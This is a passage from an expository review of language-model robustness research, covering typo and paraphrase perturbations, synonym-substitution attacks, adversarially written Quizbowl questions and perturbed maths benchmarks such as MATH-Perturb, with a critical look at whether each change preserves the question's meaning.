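A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) used the small model GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of personal stories and of rewrites by three models. The originals had a perplexity of 22.8, compared with 17.7 for GPT-5.4's rewrites, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet's and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) likewise found that rewording by a Llama model greatly reduced perplexity.

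Quality control can strengthen this effect. Chataigner and colleagues, for example, rejected paraphrases whose perplexity was too high compared with the original, since this often indicates unnatural language. But this filter may also remove the unusual phrasings that real users write and models handle worst.

However, nobody has shown that lower perplexity makes a question easier to answer. Kostić and colleagues' results offer a partial check because Llama 3.3 70B both wrote the paraphrases and was tested on them. If a model's own phrasing were easier for it, Llama's score should have dropped less than other models' scores. It dropped 9.3 points with synonyms and 1.6 with new sentence structures, almost the same as for GPT-5 mini, which had a similar original score. This is evidence against a special advantage for the model that wrote the paraphrases, but machine-written text might still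 be easier than human-written text for all the models.

Other effects make models look less robust than they are. A faulty paraphrase can change the question or make it unclear. Models may also have memorised the original questions during training, an advantage that rewording removes. Lunardi and colleagues found that rewording tended to lower the scores of more models on older benchmarks, which models are more likely to have seen, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant.

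Paraphrases written by people would avoid the problem of machine-written style. *State of What Art?* (2024) found that instructions people had reworded after the models were trained caused inconsistencies similar to those from automatic paraphrases, which suggests that the sensitivity is not just a product of machine-written text. But the study tested older models on instructions, and people had changed both words and structure. Testing syntax in the same way would require people to change only the structure of new questions that models could not have memorised.

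## When a change of wording also changes the question

A typo or a rewording reveals brittleness only if the question's meaning stays the same. Treating most of the losses in the preceding sections as brittleness assumes that it did, but only some of the researchers checked this with human readers.

### How well people read jumbled letters

Belinkov and Bisk had a German speaker translate an internet text about letter order. The text credits its claim to researchers at Cambridge University, but no such research took place there. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tested the claim by tracking people's eye movements as they read sentences with neighbouring letters swapped. The table gives the reading speeds from *jumbled letters*, a blog post about the study.

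| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | problem | 255 | |
| Inside the word | porblem | 227 | 11% |
| End of the word | problme | 189 | 26% |
| Start of the word | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The examples come from a later eye-movement study, *Eye movements when reading transposed text* (White, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), which also found that the first letters matter most. Readers in the 2006 study still answered comprehension questions fairly well, so the swaps slowed their reading more than they reduced their understanding.

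Belinkov and Bisk cite the 11% figure and Rawlinson's 1976 work as evidence that people cope easily with noisy text. But 11% is the mildest of the three results and applies to swaps of neighbouring letters. Some of the noise in their own tests was much heavier. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, a research centre in Cambridge, gives the example "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery". This follows the rule in the internet text, keeping every first and last letter in place, but is much harder to read than the original joke. Belinkov and Bisk also shuffled all the letters in words, but they had no human readers translate such text, so the translation systems' very poor results on it don't show that they failed where people succeed.

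A reader who slows down at "porblem" is presumably working out which word the writer meant. This is possible only if the letters and the rest of the sentence point to one word, as they do in "Amercian president". A reader who meets a misspelled surname or a wrong house number may be unable to tell what the original was. At the speeds in the table, swapping letters at the start of words raises the reading time for a 100-word question from 24 seconds to 37. That delay alone doesn't make an adversarial example invalid, but losing information the reader can't recover does.

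### Typos that change the content

Typos in numbers are the clearest case, which is why Zhao and colleagues excluded numbers from MulTypo's typos. Zhu and colleagues describe their typos as preserving the intended meaning, but their letter swaps sometimes hit numbers. They analysed 237 cases in which a model had solved the clean maths problem. When a swap hit a number, the answer became wrong in 77% of cases, compared with 33% when it hit only other words. Whether a number was hit was the only significant predictor of an error among those tested, which included the share of damaged tokens and the amount of diverted attention.

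Zhu and colleagues explain that a quantity usually appears only once in a problem, that the surrounding text can't supply it, and that no spelling corrector can find a damaged number because it still looks valid. In effect, they concede that the question has changed. For example, a swap in the problem about Janet's ducks could turn 16 eggs a day into 61. After eating three and baking with four, Janet would have 54 left to sell at $2 each and would earn $108. A model that gives this answer has reasoned correctly, but it would be marked wrong if the answer key still had $18.

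This affects how to read the results for GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study. With reasoning on, it solved 96 of 100 clean maths problems, 87 with keyboard typos and 73 with letter swaps. Some of the 23 answers it lost to swaps may be correct solutions to altered problems. A model that reasons more reliably would produce more of these apparent errors, because it would solve the altered problem correctly. But the four open models also failed in a third of the cases without a damaged number, so swaps in ordinary words cause real errors too.

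A typo can also produce another real word, as when swapping two letters turns "three" into "there". The recorded human errors that Belinkov and Bisk inserted into French sentences included such words, in the form of wrongly chosen homophones. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of open Arabic language models, describes a test in which native speakers asked an earlier Jais model questions with various kinds of errors. The model recovered the intended meaning almost every time, except when a typo produced another word. In a question about the physical benefits of fasting (*al-siyām*), changing one letter produced "the hunter" (*al-sayyād*), and the model explained the benefits of hunting.

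Most people would probably guess that the writer meant fasting, so this example still counts as a failure of the model. Real-word errors don't always mislead models. Zhu and colleagues replaced words with others that sound the same, as speech-recognition software might. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93 of 100 maths problems with one word in ten replaced and 94 with two in ten, compared with 95 with no words replaced.

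Sometimes even a careful reader can't tell what the writer meant. *Jais 3* gives the example of a user who wants to compare the growth of start-ups in Riyadh with the trends in "Duba", which could be a misspelling of Dubai or the name of a Saudi city. In an Arabic request for traffic data, one extra letter may have turned Riyadh into the word for sport. The developers had another model generate 12,619 such requests, excluded misspellings with an obvious correction, such as "teh", and kept 10,000. They wanted their model to assume the most likely meaning when that was safe and to ask when a wrong guess could make the answer useless. They didn't use these requests in the final training because their final model no longer showed the weakness.

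Ordinary typo tests can't reward a model for asking for clarification. If the original question was about Dubai, only an answer about Dubai counts as correct. But the misspelling has changed the best response, and a competent person might well ask for clarification too.

### Paraphrases that drift

Paraphrasing programs often lose part of the meaning. Iyyer and colleagues selected 100 pairs of original and paraphrase in which the sentence structure had changed, and had three crowd workers rate each pair. For paraphrases written to a template, 62.3% of the ratings were "grammatical paraphrase", 19.3% "ungrammatical paraphrase" and 18.3% "no paraphrase". All of these paraphrases had passed an automatic filter for similar meaning.

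Workers rated 17.7% of plain back-translations "no paraphrase", almost as high a share as for the sentences with controlled structure, so controlling the structure was not the main cause of the drift. Changing the back-translation search to produce more diverse sentences raised the share from 17.7% to 49%.

Longer texts are harder still. Wallace and colleagues applied this kind of program to questions from Quizbowl, a quiz competition in which each question is a paragraph of several clues, and only 3% of the paraphrases were valid. Length explains part of this. Their questions have about five sentences each, and if each sentence independently had an 82% chance of keeping its meaning, all five would keep it in about 36% of cases. A 3% rate would require a chance of about 50% per sentence. Quiz sentences therefore seem harder to paraphrase than ordinary ones, perhaps because so much depends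 on exact names. For example, one clue to the opera *Madama Butterfly* is the name of its consul, Sharpless, and a paraphrase that garbles the name loses the clue.

### Negated statements about what someone should do

Some studies reverse a statement to test whether the model's answer reverses too. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) did this with 14 ethical dilemmas and 23 models. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford an operation that may save his daughter from permanent disability, and he knows a business that would be easy to break into. Each model had to agree or disagree with four statements, presented one at a time, and judged each statement 30 times.

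To compare the answers, Elkins and Chun converted them into endorsements of the act. Agreeing that the family should rob the store counts as endorsing the robbery, and so does disagreeing that they should not rob it. The table shows the statements for this dilemma and the average endorsement rates over all 14 dilemmas.

| Statement | Counts as endorsement | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models |
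|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They should rob the store to pay for the surgery." | Agree | 29% | 25% | 31% |
| "They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery." | Disagree | 80% | 40% | 27% |
| "They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store." | Agree | 46% | 34% | 34% |
| "They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store." | Disagree | 97% | 61% | 49% |

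If $P(f)$ is the share of a model's 30 answers to statement $f$ that endorse the act, the model's inconsistency on that dilemma is

$$\max_f P(f) - \min_f P(f)$$

The average was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.00 and OLMo 3 7B averaged 1.00. Reasoning helped in some cases, such as Grok 4.1, where it reduced the figure from 0.48 to 0.23.

Elkins and Chun call the four versions logically equivalent once the answers are converted, but they are not paraphrases. "They should not rob the store" contradicts "They should rob the store", so a model that gave both the same answer would usually be wrong. The conversion is also doubtful. Let $O(a)$ mean that someone ought to do $a$. Rejecting "they should not do $a$" means accepting $\neg O(\neg a)$, which implies only that $a$ is permissible, not that they ought to do it. Someone who thinks the robbery would be permissible but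 not a duty can reject both statements without contradiction, yet the measure gives this view the maximum inconsistency of 1.

The last statement adds another difficulty because it rejects both the robbery and saving the daughter. Someone who opposes the robbery might still hesitate to agree that the family should not save her. All three groups of models endorsed this statement more often than any other. Elkins and Chun acknowledge that the versions may differ in what they imply, since saying that someone should not do something suggests that the person was considering it.

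Elkins and Chun suggest that the small open models overlook the word "not", but the raw answers don't fit this explanation well. The models agreed with the third statement 46% of the time. If they had overlooked "not", they should have agreed with the fourth about as often, but they did so only 3% of the time. A general tendency to answer "disagree" would explain the pattern better. This would be a serious weakness, but a different one from misreading negation. A model that gave the same answer to every statement would have an inconsistency of exactly 1.00, which is what OLMo 3 7B scored.

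Factual statements would make a cleaner test than "should" statements, because anyone who rejects "Paris is not in France" has to accept "Paris is in France". Someone who rejects a "should not" statement can also reject the matching "should" statement.

### Replacing words with near-synonyms

Word-substitution attacks have received the most thorough human checks. TextFooler finds the words that most affect a classifier's prediction and replaces them with words of similar meaning until the prediction changes. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning, with 4 standing for "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28, and a similar attack called GeneticAttack averaged 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler turned "riveting" into "baffling" and a "romantic ride" into a "sappy motorbike". The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, which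 is a reasonable reading of the new text.

Earlier studies often asked people whether the original and altered texts were similar. Morris and colleagues object that people may say yes because only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning.

They then built a stricter version of the attack. TextFooler represents words and sentences as lists of numbers and measures how similar two of them are by

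$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 when $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction. The original attack accepted replacement words with a similarity of 0.5. Using human ratings, Morris and colleagues raised this limit to 0.9, set the limit for whole sentences at 0.98 and added a grammar checker. The target was BERT, trained separately for each task.

| Texts | Meaning rating, original attack | Meaning rating, stricter attack | Success, original attack | Success, stricter attack |
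|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The limit on word similarity mattered most. Without it, the attack again succeeded on more than half the texts, even with the other limits in place. Strict limits also exclude some good substitutions, so some of the successes they eliminated were valid. But BERT was still much less fragile than the original success rates suggested.

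Stricter limits don't solve the whole problem. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) argues that the method of choosing replacements is flawed. The grammar checker can't detect wrong verb forms, and many of the stricter attack's successes are ungrammatical changes to word endings.

*Adversarial GLUE* (2021), which used 14 attack methods to build a benchmark, found that around 90% of the examples from most existing methods were invalid because they either changed the meaning or misled human annotators as well. The researchers therefore had to filter the examples before using them as a test.

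Such rates are high partly because an attack keeps the rewordings that change the model's answer, and a rewording that changes the meaning often should change the answer. Suppose 18% of an attack's rewordings change the meaning, about the share Iyyer and colleagues found, and the model changes its answer on 60% of these but on only 10% of the faithful ones (both rates are invented). Out of 1,000 rewordings, the attack counts 108 successes with a changed meaning and 82 with the meaning intact. More than half of its successes are therefore invalid, even though 82% of its rewordings kept the meaning.

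*Double Perturbation* (2021) provides some evidence of this effect. Annotators judged the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym replaced a word. Their judgement stayed the same for 85% of the original texts but only 71% of the texts that an attack had constructed to make the model vulnerable to the replacement.

Whether people notice a change is separate from whether it changes the question. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 participants assessed more than 3,000 texts, some of them altered by nine attacks. They recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer. Noticeable changes are a problem for an attacker who wants to go undetected, but they don't make the examples invalid, just as ordinary typos don't.

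### Judging a change by the task's answer

The most useful way to check whether a change of wording has changed the question is to have people do the task with the changed text. They shouldn't see the original, because it would help them decipher the typos. If they still give the answer to the original, the change has preserved what the task needs. Rating how similar the two texts are is less reliable, because a change can alter a fact without affecting the answer. For example, changing a minor character's name in a film review doesn't affect whether the review is positive.

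People also make mistakes on clean text, so their accuracy on the changed text needs a comparison. If a model's accuracy falls from $m$ to $m'$ and people's from $h$ to $h'$, the model's additional loss is

$$(m - m') - (h - h')$$

If a model falls from 90% to 60% while people fall from 95% to 90%, the model has lost 25 points more than people have. With HotFlip's typos, people's accuracy fell by less than two points, so subtracting their loss barely reduces the classifier's. The same comparison works for questions that people write from scratch. Wallace and colleagues had experienced quiz players answer 60 questions written to defeat a model and 60 standard ones. The players got 89.7% of the questions written to defeat the model right and 84.2% of the standard ones, so the new questions were no harder for them.

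Testing people on the reworded questions also helps identify changes that keep the same correct answer but remove a clue needed to find it. If people can no longer find the answer, a model's failure to do so isn't evidence of brittleness. If they disagree about what the question means, as they might with "Duba", the test should either drop the question or accept a request for clarification. If a typo has changed a number, someone has to work out the new answer before marking the model wrong.

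## Quiz questions written to defeat a model

Typos and paraphrases alter existing questions. In a method known as adversarial writing, Wallace and colleagues had people write new questions while a program showed them how a model was answering, so that they could revise a question until the model failed. The researchers' data only partly support their claim that the resulting questions are hard because of their semantic content.

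### A quiz that players can interrupt

In Quizbowl, a moderator reads a question aloud to teams from schools and universities, and the first player to press a buzzer interrupts and answers. A correct answer earns ten points, and a wrong interruption usually loses five. The clues run from hard to easy, so players who know more can answer sooner. A question about *Madama Butterfly*, for example, starts with the aria "Un Bel Di", moves on to minor characters, and mentions Puccini and the American lieutenant only at the end.

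This order is right for people but not for computers. Few people memorise the arias of every opera, but a simple search program can answer the *Madama Butterfly* question as soon as it reads "Un Bel Di". Similarly, the word "martensite" appears only in questions about steel, so a program needs only a rule linking the two words. Wallace and colleagues wanted questions that such rules couldn't answer.

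### What the writers saw on the screen

The writers worked against two systems. One was a retrieval system, which searches for stored text that has the same words as the question. The other was a recurrent neural network, which reads a text word by word and then picks from a fixed list of answers. All writers worked against the retrieval system in the first round and against either system in the second. For the second round, the researchers trained both systems on about 110,000 earlier Quizbowl questions and extended the list of possible answers from 11,000 to 25,000.

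As a writer typed, the interface showed the system's five best guesses and the point in the question at which it first got the answer right. It also highlighted the words that had contributed most to the guess. For the retrieval system, these were the words that matched stored text. For the neural network, the program estimated how much the network's confidence $f$ in its answer would fall if a word were missing. If $v_i$ is the list of numbers that represents word $i$, the estimate is

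$$f(v_i) - f(0) \approx \frac{\partial f}{\partial v_i} \cdot v_i$$

The derivative gives the effect of a tiny change in $v_i$, and multiplying it by $v_i$ estimates the effect of the full change from zero to $v_i$. If a word's list were (0.5, −1) and the derivatives were (0.4, −0.2), the estimate would be 0.5 × 0.4 + (−1) × (−0.2) = 0.4, so removing the word (setting its list to zeros) should lower the network's confidence by about 40 percentage points. The real lists had 300 numbers. HotFlip uses the same kind of estimate, but here a person decided what to do with it.

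The writers came from the Quizbowl community and knew its rules for a fair question. They had no time limit and could submit a question even if it didn't defeat the system.

### One question, rewritten step by step

Wallace and colleagues illustrate the process with a question about Johannes Brahms:

1. The writer begins by saying that Karl Ferdinand Pohl showed this composer the pieces behind his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*. The system answers "Brahms" before it even reaches the title.
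2. The writer sees that Pohl's name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article and replaces it with his job, "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein". The new sentence also gives the theme's name, "Chorale St. Antoni", and mentions that Ignaz Pleyel may have composed it. The system now answers "Chopin".
3. The writer adds that the composer turned the theme into "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" during a summer in Tutzing. The system recognises the title and answers "Brahms" again.
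4. The writer gives the title in German, "Variationen über ein Thema von Haydn", and the system fails.

Replacing Pohl's name changed the question's content, because a reader who knows that Pohl worked with Brahms now also has to know that Pohl was the archivist. *Seeing How Computers "Think" Helps Humans Stump Machines*, the University of Maryland's press article about the study, describes this edit as leaving the question's meaning unchanged. Translating the title mainly changed the surface form. The system failed after both edits, so the question doesn't show which kind of change does more harm.

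Other edits had mixed results. In a question about conic sections, the interface highlighted "ellipse" and "parabola". The writer removed them and added a formula, one third of πr² times the height, and the retrieval system answered "sphere". The question calls this formula an area, but it gives the volume of a cone, so the edit defeated the system with a faulty clue. In a question about Huey Long, another writer replaced Charles Coughlin's name with a description of him as a Catholic priest and radio host. The neural network still answered correctly, and the writer gave up.

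Several writers said in interviews that the interface was most useful for revealing stock clues, which recur in many questions. One had not realised that Kraków becoming a free city was a stock clue for the Congress of Vienna until the model immediately matched it to the answer. The writers therefore spent much of their effort avoiding facts and phrases that the systems had already stored.

### How people and models did

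In total, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 against the retrieval system and 406 against the neural network. The questions covered subjects from science to religion and averaged 107 words, compared with 134 for ordinary quiz questions.

To check that people could answer them, the researchers read 60 of the new questions and 60 from a high-school championship to current and former college players. The players answered 89.7% of the new questions correctly and 84.2% of the championship questions, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). They interrupted significantly earlier on the new questions, with 41.6% of the question still unread, compared with 28.3% for the championship questions. The new questions were therefore, if anything, slightly easier for people.

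Wallace and colleagues had already published these figures in 2018, when all their questions targeted the retrieval system, so the check does not cover the questions written against the neural network. Those were used at a later live event, where players found the adversarial questions about as difficult as ordinary ones.

The models did much worse on the new questions. The researchers also tested a deep averaging network, a simple neural network that no writer had worked against. Its accuracy on complete questions fell from 54.1% on ordinary ones to 32.4% on those written against the retrieval system. Subtracting the change in people's accuracy gives the model's additional loss:

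$$(54.1 - 32.4) - (84.2 - 89.7) = 27.2 \text{ points}$$

If the players' small improvement was due to chance, the additional loss is about 22 points. Both figures are rough because the people and the model were compared against different sets of ordinary questions.

The gap was widest in the middle third of the questions, where players interrupt most often. Models could rarely use the opening clues of either kind of question, and the easy final clues helped them on both.

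The researchers also arranged live matches. Studio Ousia's system, the strongest Quizbowl program at the time, combined a neural network with text search and a database of facts. In 2017 it had beaten a team of experts by 475 to 200 on ordinary questions. On 40 questions written against the retrieval system, it lost to a team of similar strength by 300 to 30. The match was in June 2018, according to QANTA's *Competitions*, the organising project's history of these events. At the end of that year, seven human teams faced several systems on more than 400 questions written against the neural network. The human teams won every match, though a few were close.

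The score of 300 to 30 exaggerates the gap in ability, because only the first correct answer earns points. A system that answered every question correctly but always one sentence after its opponents would score nothing. Still, Studio Ousia's system was also less accurate on the adversarial questions, even though no writer had seen its guesses.

### Six reasons why the questions were hard

Wallace and colleagues read the edit histories of 100 randomly chosen questions and sorted the difficulties into six kinds. Some questions had more than one kind, so the shares add up to 116%.

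| Kind of difficulty | Share | Example clue and correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 38% | "Name this self-inflicted method of death" (suicide) | Arthur Miller |
| Novel clue | 26% | A critic praised this play for getting the price of eggs right (*The Little Foxes*) | Not given |
| Multi-step reasoning | 25% | The "I Have a Dream" speech took place at a building dedicated to this man (Abraham Lincoln) | Martin Luther King Jr. |
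| Composing seen clues | 15% | This man died at the Battle of the Thames, and his brother was Tenskwatawa (Tecumseh) | Battle of Tippecanoe |
| Entity-type distractor | 7% | This president was edited into the film *Contact* and played the saxophone on television (Bill Clinton) | Don Cheadle |
| Logic and calculation | 5% | This number is 150 more than the number of Spartans at Thermopylae (450) | Battle of Thermopylae |

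The researchers class multi-step reasoning, combining clues seen in training, and logic and calculation as reasoning. The memorial question in the Gettysburg example builds on the Lincoln clue. The training data mentioned Tecumseh's death in a question whose answer was "Battle of the Thames", so a system had to work back from the battle to the man. The Thermopylae question requires adding 150 to 300, which neither a search program nor a network that picks from a list of answers was built to do.

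They class the other three kinds as distracting clues. In the Clinton question, the reference to a film suggests the answer is an actor. The neural network had answered correctly when it saw the saxophone clue in training, so it knew enough to answer, but the extra clue misled it. This error is closer to those caused by the distractor sentences Jia and Liang added to passages than to a failure of reasoning.

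### How much of the difficulty is content

The three reasoning categories add up to 45%, so at least 55 of the 100 questions had no difficulty that the researchers classed as reasoning. Liu (2024), in *A novel interface for adversarial trivia question-writing*, reports that 71% had distracting clues, but this figure is the sum of overlapping categories. If every question belonged to at least one category, the true share is between 55% and 71%.

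Paraphrase, the largest category, fits the claim about semantic content least well. In training, the neural network had correctly answered "suicide" to a clue about taking one's own life. Its failure when a writer reworded the same idea shows brittleness. The University of Maryland also lists paraphrase under linguistic phenomena, not reasoning, and gives the example of changing "jump from a cliff" to "leap from a precipice".

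Wallace and colleagues reply that many of the paraphrases change more than syntax. The suicide clue does, since it shares almost no words with the original. But new words are still a change of surface form, so this shows only that the paraphrases were not purely syntactic.

The reply is stronger when a writer replaced a name with a description, because the reader then needs an additional fact. Liu gives examples of this kind of edit and of simple rewording in a question about Aaron Copland. Changing "its final movement" to "its finale" affects only the wording. Liu also rewrites a clue that names Copland's opera *The Tender Land* so that it asks about a 1954 opera inspired by James Agee's book on Southern sharecroppers. The reader then has to identify the book, the opera, and its composer, in that order. Wallace and colleagues don't say how many of their paraphrases were of each kind.

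The overlap between adversarial questions and training questions suggests that writers did more than reword familiar clues. On average, 40% of the words and 8% of the two-word sequences in an adversarial question also appeared in training questions with the same answer, compared with 37% and 5% for ordinary questions. Rewording alone should have lowered both figures. The overlap in names did fall, from 46% to 38%, and to 35% in the questions written against the retrieval system. Writers evidently avoided names that the systems associated with the answer, either by replacing them with descriptions or by choosing other facts.

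The deep averaging network averages the representations of all the words in a question, so word order doesn't affect its output. Syntactic changes that only rearrange words therefore can't explain why it lost more than 20 points. The writers must have used different words, different facts or both. In 2018, Wallace and colleagues suggested that the network couldn't capture the "difficult wording" of the questions, which is hard to reconcile with their later emphasis on semantic content.

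Novel clues are hard because of their content, since rewording them wouldn't supply a fact the system has never encountered. But they reveal missing knowledge more than faulty reasoning. A critic's remark about the price of eggs in *The Little Foxes* appeared in neither the training questions nor Wikipedia, and most people wouldn't know it either. The human check doesn't show whether people knew such clues, because it measured accuracy on whole questions, and a player who misses an obscure clue can wait for an easier one. In 2018, the researchers left novel clues out of their analysis because such clues "trivially break systems".

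Some novel clues, however, draw on common knowledge. One described a man who appears on the one-dollar bill, whom many people would recognise as George Washington. A system that fails on this clue lacks that knowledge, so its failure is more revealing than a failure on the clue about the price of eggs.

The 406 questions written against the neural network are the strongest evidence against the claim that these questions are hard because they require reasoning, since they hardly lowered the retrieval system's accuracy. The retrieval system only matches words and can't reason through several steps, so a question it can answer doesn't require much reasoning. Wallace and colleagues suggest that the neural network was more sensitive to phrasing, while the retrieval system depended on specific words.

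They also found that a novel clue could disrupt the network's answer even when the question contained another clue that it could normally answer from. The network could identify Tiananmen Square from a mention of the *World Economic Herald*, a Chinese newspaper. When a writer added a clue about "the history of shaving", the joking name for a poster that runs from the bearded Marx to the clean-shaven Mao, the network no longer responded to the newspaper's name. Such additions had little effect on the retrieval system. Much of the difficulty of this third of the dataset therefore came from a weakness of one kind of model.

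The 807 questions written against the retrieval system are better evidence of hard content, because they also defeated both neural networks and Studio Ousia's program. But these systems had all learned from earlier Quizbowl questions and probably lacked many of the same facts, so their shared failures could reflect missing knowledge as well as an inability to reason. The clearest support for the claim is in questions like those about Lincoln and Tecumseh, where the systems' training data contained the necessary facts but the systems failed to connect them.

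### Later models on the same kind of question

Newer models have long since replaced all these systems. *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4, released in 2023, answered 80% of the questions correctly after only 60% of the clues. The deep averaging network had answered 32.4% of the first-round questions correctly with all the clues. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) also found that the dataset became much easier for models between 2020 and 2024. Part of the improvement could come from memorization, since the questions were freely available online before GPT-4 was trained.

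Memorization can't explain the results of live matches, because the questions are new. In 2024, GPT-4o won 14 of its 18 games against human teams, according to QANTA's *2024 Human vs. Computer Competition*. Experienced writers wrote the questions while seeing the guesses of an older model, GPT-3.5. This result is very different from the 300 to 30 defeat of 2018, although many of the 2024 human teams were probably weaker than the national-level players in the earlier match.

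Question writers could still find weaknesses in 2025. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, tested 16 programs built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. The programs' accuracy on new adversarial questions ranged from 30% to 80%. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* describes a question about a rapper whose clues pointed towards Nas, Kanye West and Machiavelli. Strong human players worked out the answer, while programs gave wrong answers with high confidence. Another question described works by Clara Schumann, and programs answered "Liszt" or "Chopin". These errors resemble the older network's confusion of Bill Clinton with Don Cheadle. The organisers chose these examples because they were striking, so they don't show how common such errors were.

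Stronger models have also made it harder to write a fair question that defeats them. In *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024) found that some writers resorted to vague or subjective questions that confused people too. One question asked for a film about one of the "most popular" video-game characters. Only 57% of the trivia experts' questions and 38% of the college students' were acceptable.

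## Other ways to make the content hard

The quiz writers wrote new questions and could change everything at once, which makes it hard to tell why a model failed. Other methods control more of what changes.

| Method | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Small edits | Nearly all the words | The answer, and sometimes the method for finding it |
| Irrelevant additions | The question and its answer | The amount of material the reader has to ignore |
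| Adversarial writing in rounds | The task and the rules for a valid example | The examples and the model that writers try to defeat |
| Selection by failure | The questions themselves | Which of them end up in the test |

### Small edits that change the answer

Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets in 2020. People who knew a dataset well made small edits to its test examples, usually so that the correct answer changed, to see whether models would change their answers too. For example, replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes the correct label, and a model that gives both versions the same label is overstable. The same edit would be a mistake in an attack with typos or synonyms, where the correct label has to stay the same. Across ten datasets, models did worse on the edited examples than on the originals, by up to 25%.

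Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to mathematics in *MATH-Perturb*, using 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions. Twelve PhD students wrote a simple variant of each problem, which the original solution method still solves, and a hard variant, which it doesn't. Both variants had to stay close to the original wording and have a new answer, so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating the old one.

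In one original problem, each of the 23 people at a party shakes hands with at least two others, and the task is to find the smallest possible number of handshakes. Each handshake involves two people, so the answer is 23 × 2 / 2 = 23. The simple variant has five guests, so the answer is 5. The hard variant keeps the 23 guests but requires at least three handshakes each. Since 23 × 3 / 2 is 34.5, one guest has to shake a fourth hand, and the answer is 35.

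The method barely changes there. It changes much more in a problem that asks which values this function can take:

$$y = \frac{x^2+3x+2}{x+1}$$

The numerator is $(x+1)(x+2)$, so the function equals $x+2$ everywhere except at $x=-1$, where it is undefined. It therefore takes every value except 1. The simple variant has $x+2$ in the denominator, and the same cancelling gives every value except −1. (The overview figure in the paper's first version excludes −1 and −2 instead, which are the forbidden values of $x$, not of $y$.) The hard variant has just $x$ in the denominator, so nothing cancels:

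$$y = x + 3 + \frac{2}{x}$$

The sum $x + 2/x$ is at least $2\sqrt{2}$ for positive $x$ and at most $-2\sqrt{2}$ for negative $x$. The function therefore takes no values between $3-2\sqrt{2}$ and $3+2\sqrt{2}$, roughly 0.17 and 5.83. GPT-4o still excluded only a single point, answering that the function takes every value except 0.

The table shows how many problems some of the 18 models solved.

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
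|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8% | 77.4% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

All of these models are from 2024, so the scores are out of date. Later models are also very robust to rewording. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), GPT-5 solved 97.7% of a set of maths problems and 96.9% of their reworded versions.

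### Did the models reuse a memorised method?

Huang and colleagues argue that models memorise techniques and apply them without checking whether they still fit. The lower scores don't prove this, because the hard variants require more difficult mathematics by design. The researchers also didn't test how many more mistakes people make on the hard variants.

The errors are more informative. In one problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random to give a presentation. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a set order, and the first and third must each sit next to the second. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this variant right in ten of 20 attempts. In three of its ten errors, it reduced the new condition to the old one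 and answered 1/12.

Another hard variant asks for the smallest integer that solves an equation, where the original asked for all such integers. The answer is 10, but in five of 20 attempts o1-mini did the harder algebra correctly and then gave both 10 and 13, listing every solution as the original question required. It made no other mistakes.

These two models evidently could solve the problems, so a lack of mathematical skill doesn't explain the errors. It is less clear how common such errors are. The researchers attributed 8 of 20 sampled errors by o1-mini and 5 of 20 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to memorisation, but samples this small give only a very rough estimate. No model gave the original problem's answer to the hard variant in more than 16% of its errors.

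Huang and colleagues also showed the models the original problem with its solution before giving them the new one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 58.4% to 83.2% on the simple variants and from 38.7% to 49.5% on the hard ones. On the hard variants, the example corrected 24 of o1-mini's wrong answers but made 24 of its right answers wrong. The researchers conclude that the old solution misleads models about as often as it helps them.

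This conclusion is too strong. A model that solves a problem in only half its attempts will switch between right and wrong answers even when the prompt stays the same. A better comparison is with a worked example of an unrelated problem from the same subject. With such an example, o1-mini solved 76.0% of the hard variants and GPT-4o solved 37.3%. With the original solution instead, they solved 78.5% and 43.0%. On balance, the original solution was more useful than an unrelated one, even where its method no longer worked.

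The clearest case of memorisation in the data is MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics. Some of the original problems come from MATH's training set and others from its test set. The model solved 32.3% of the training problems but only 7.3% of their simple variants, which change the details of each problem. It solved 5.2% of the test problems and 7.8% of their simple variants. The strongest models did not show this pattern.

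### Separating a new setting from a harder problem

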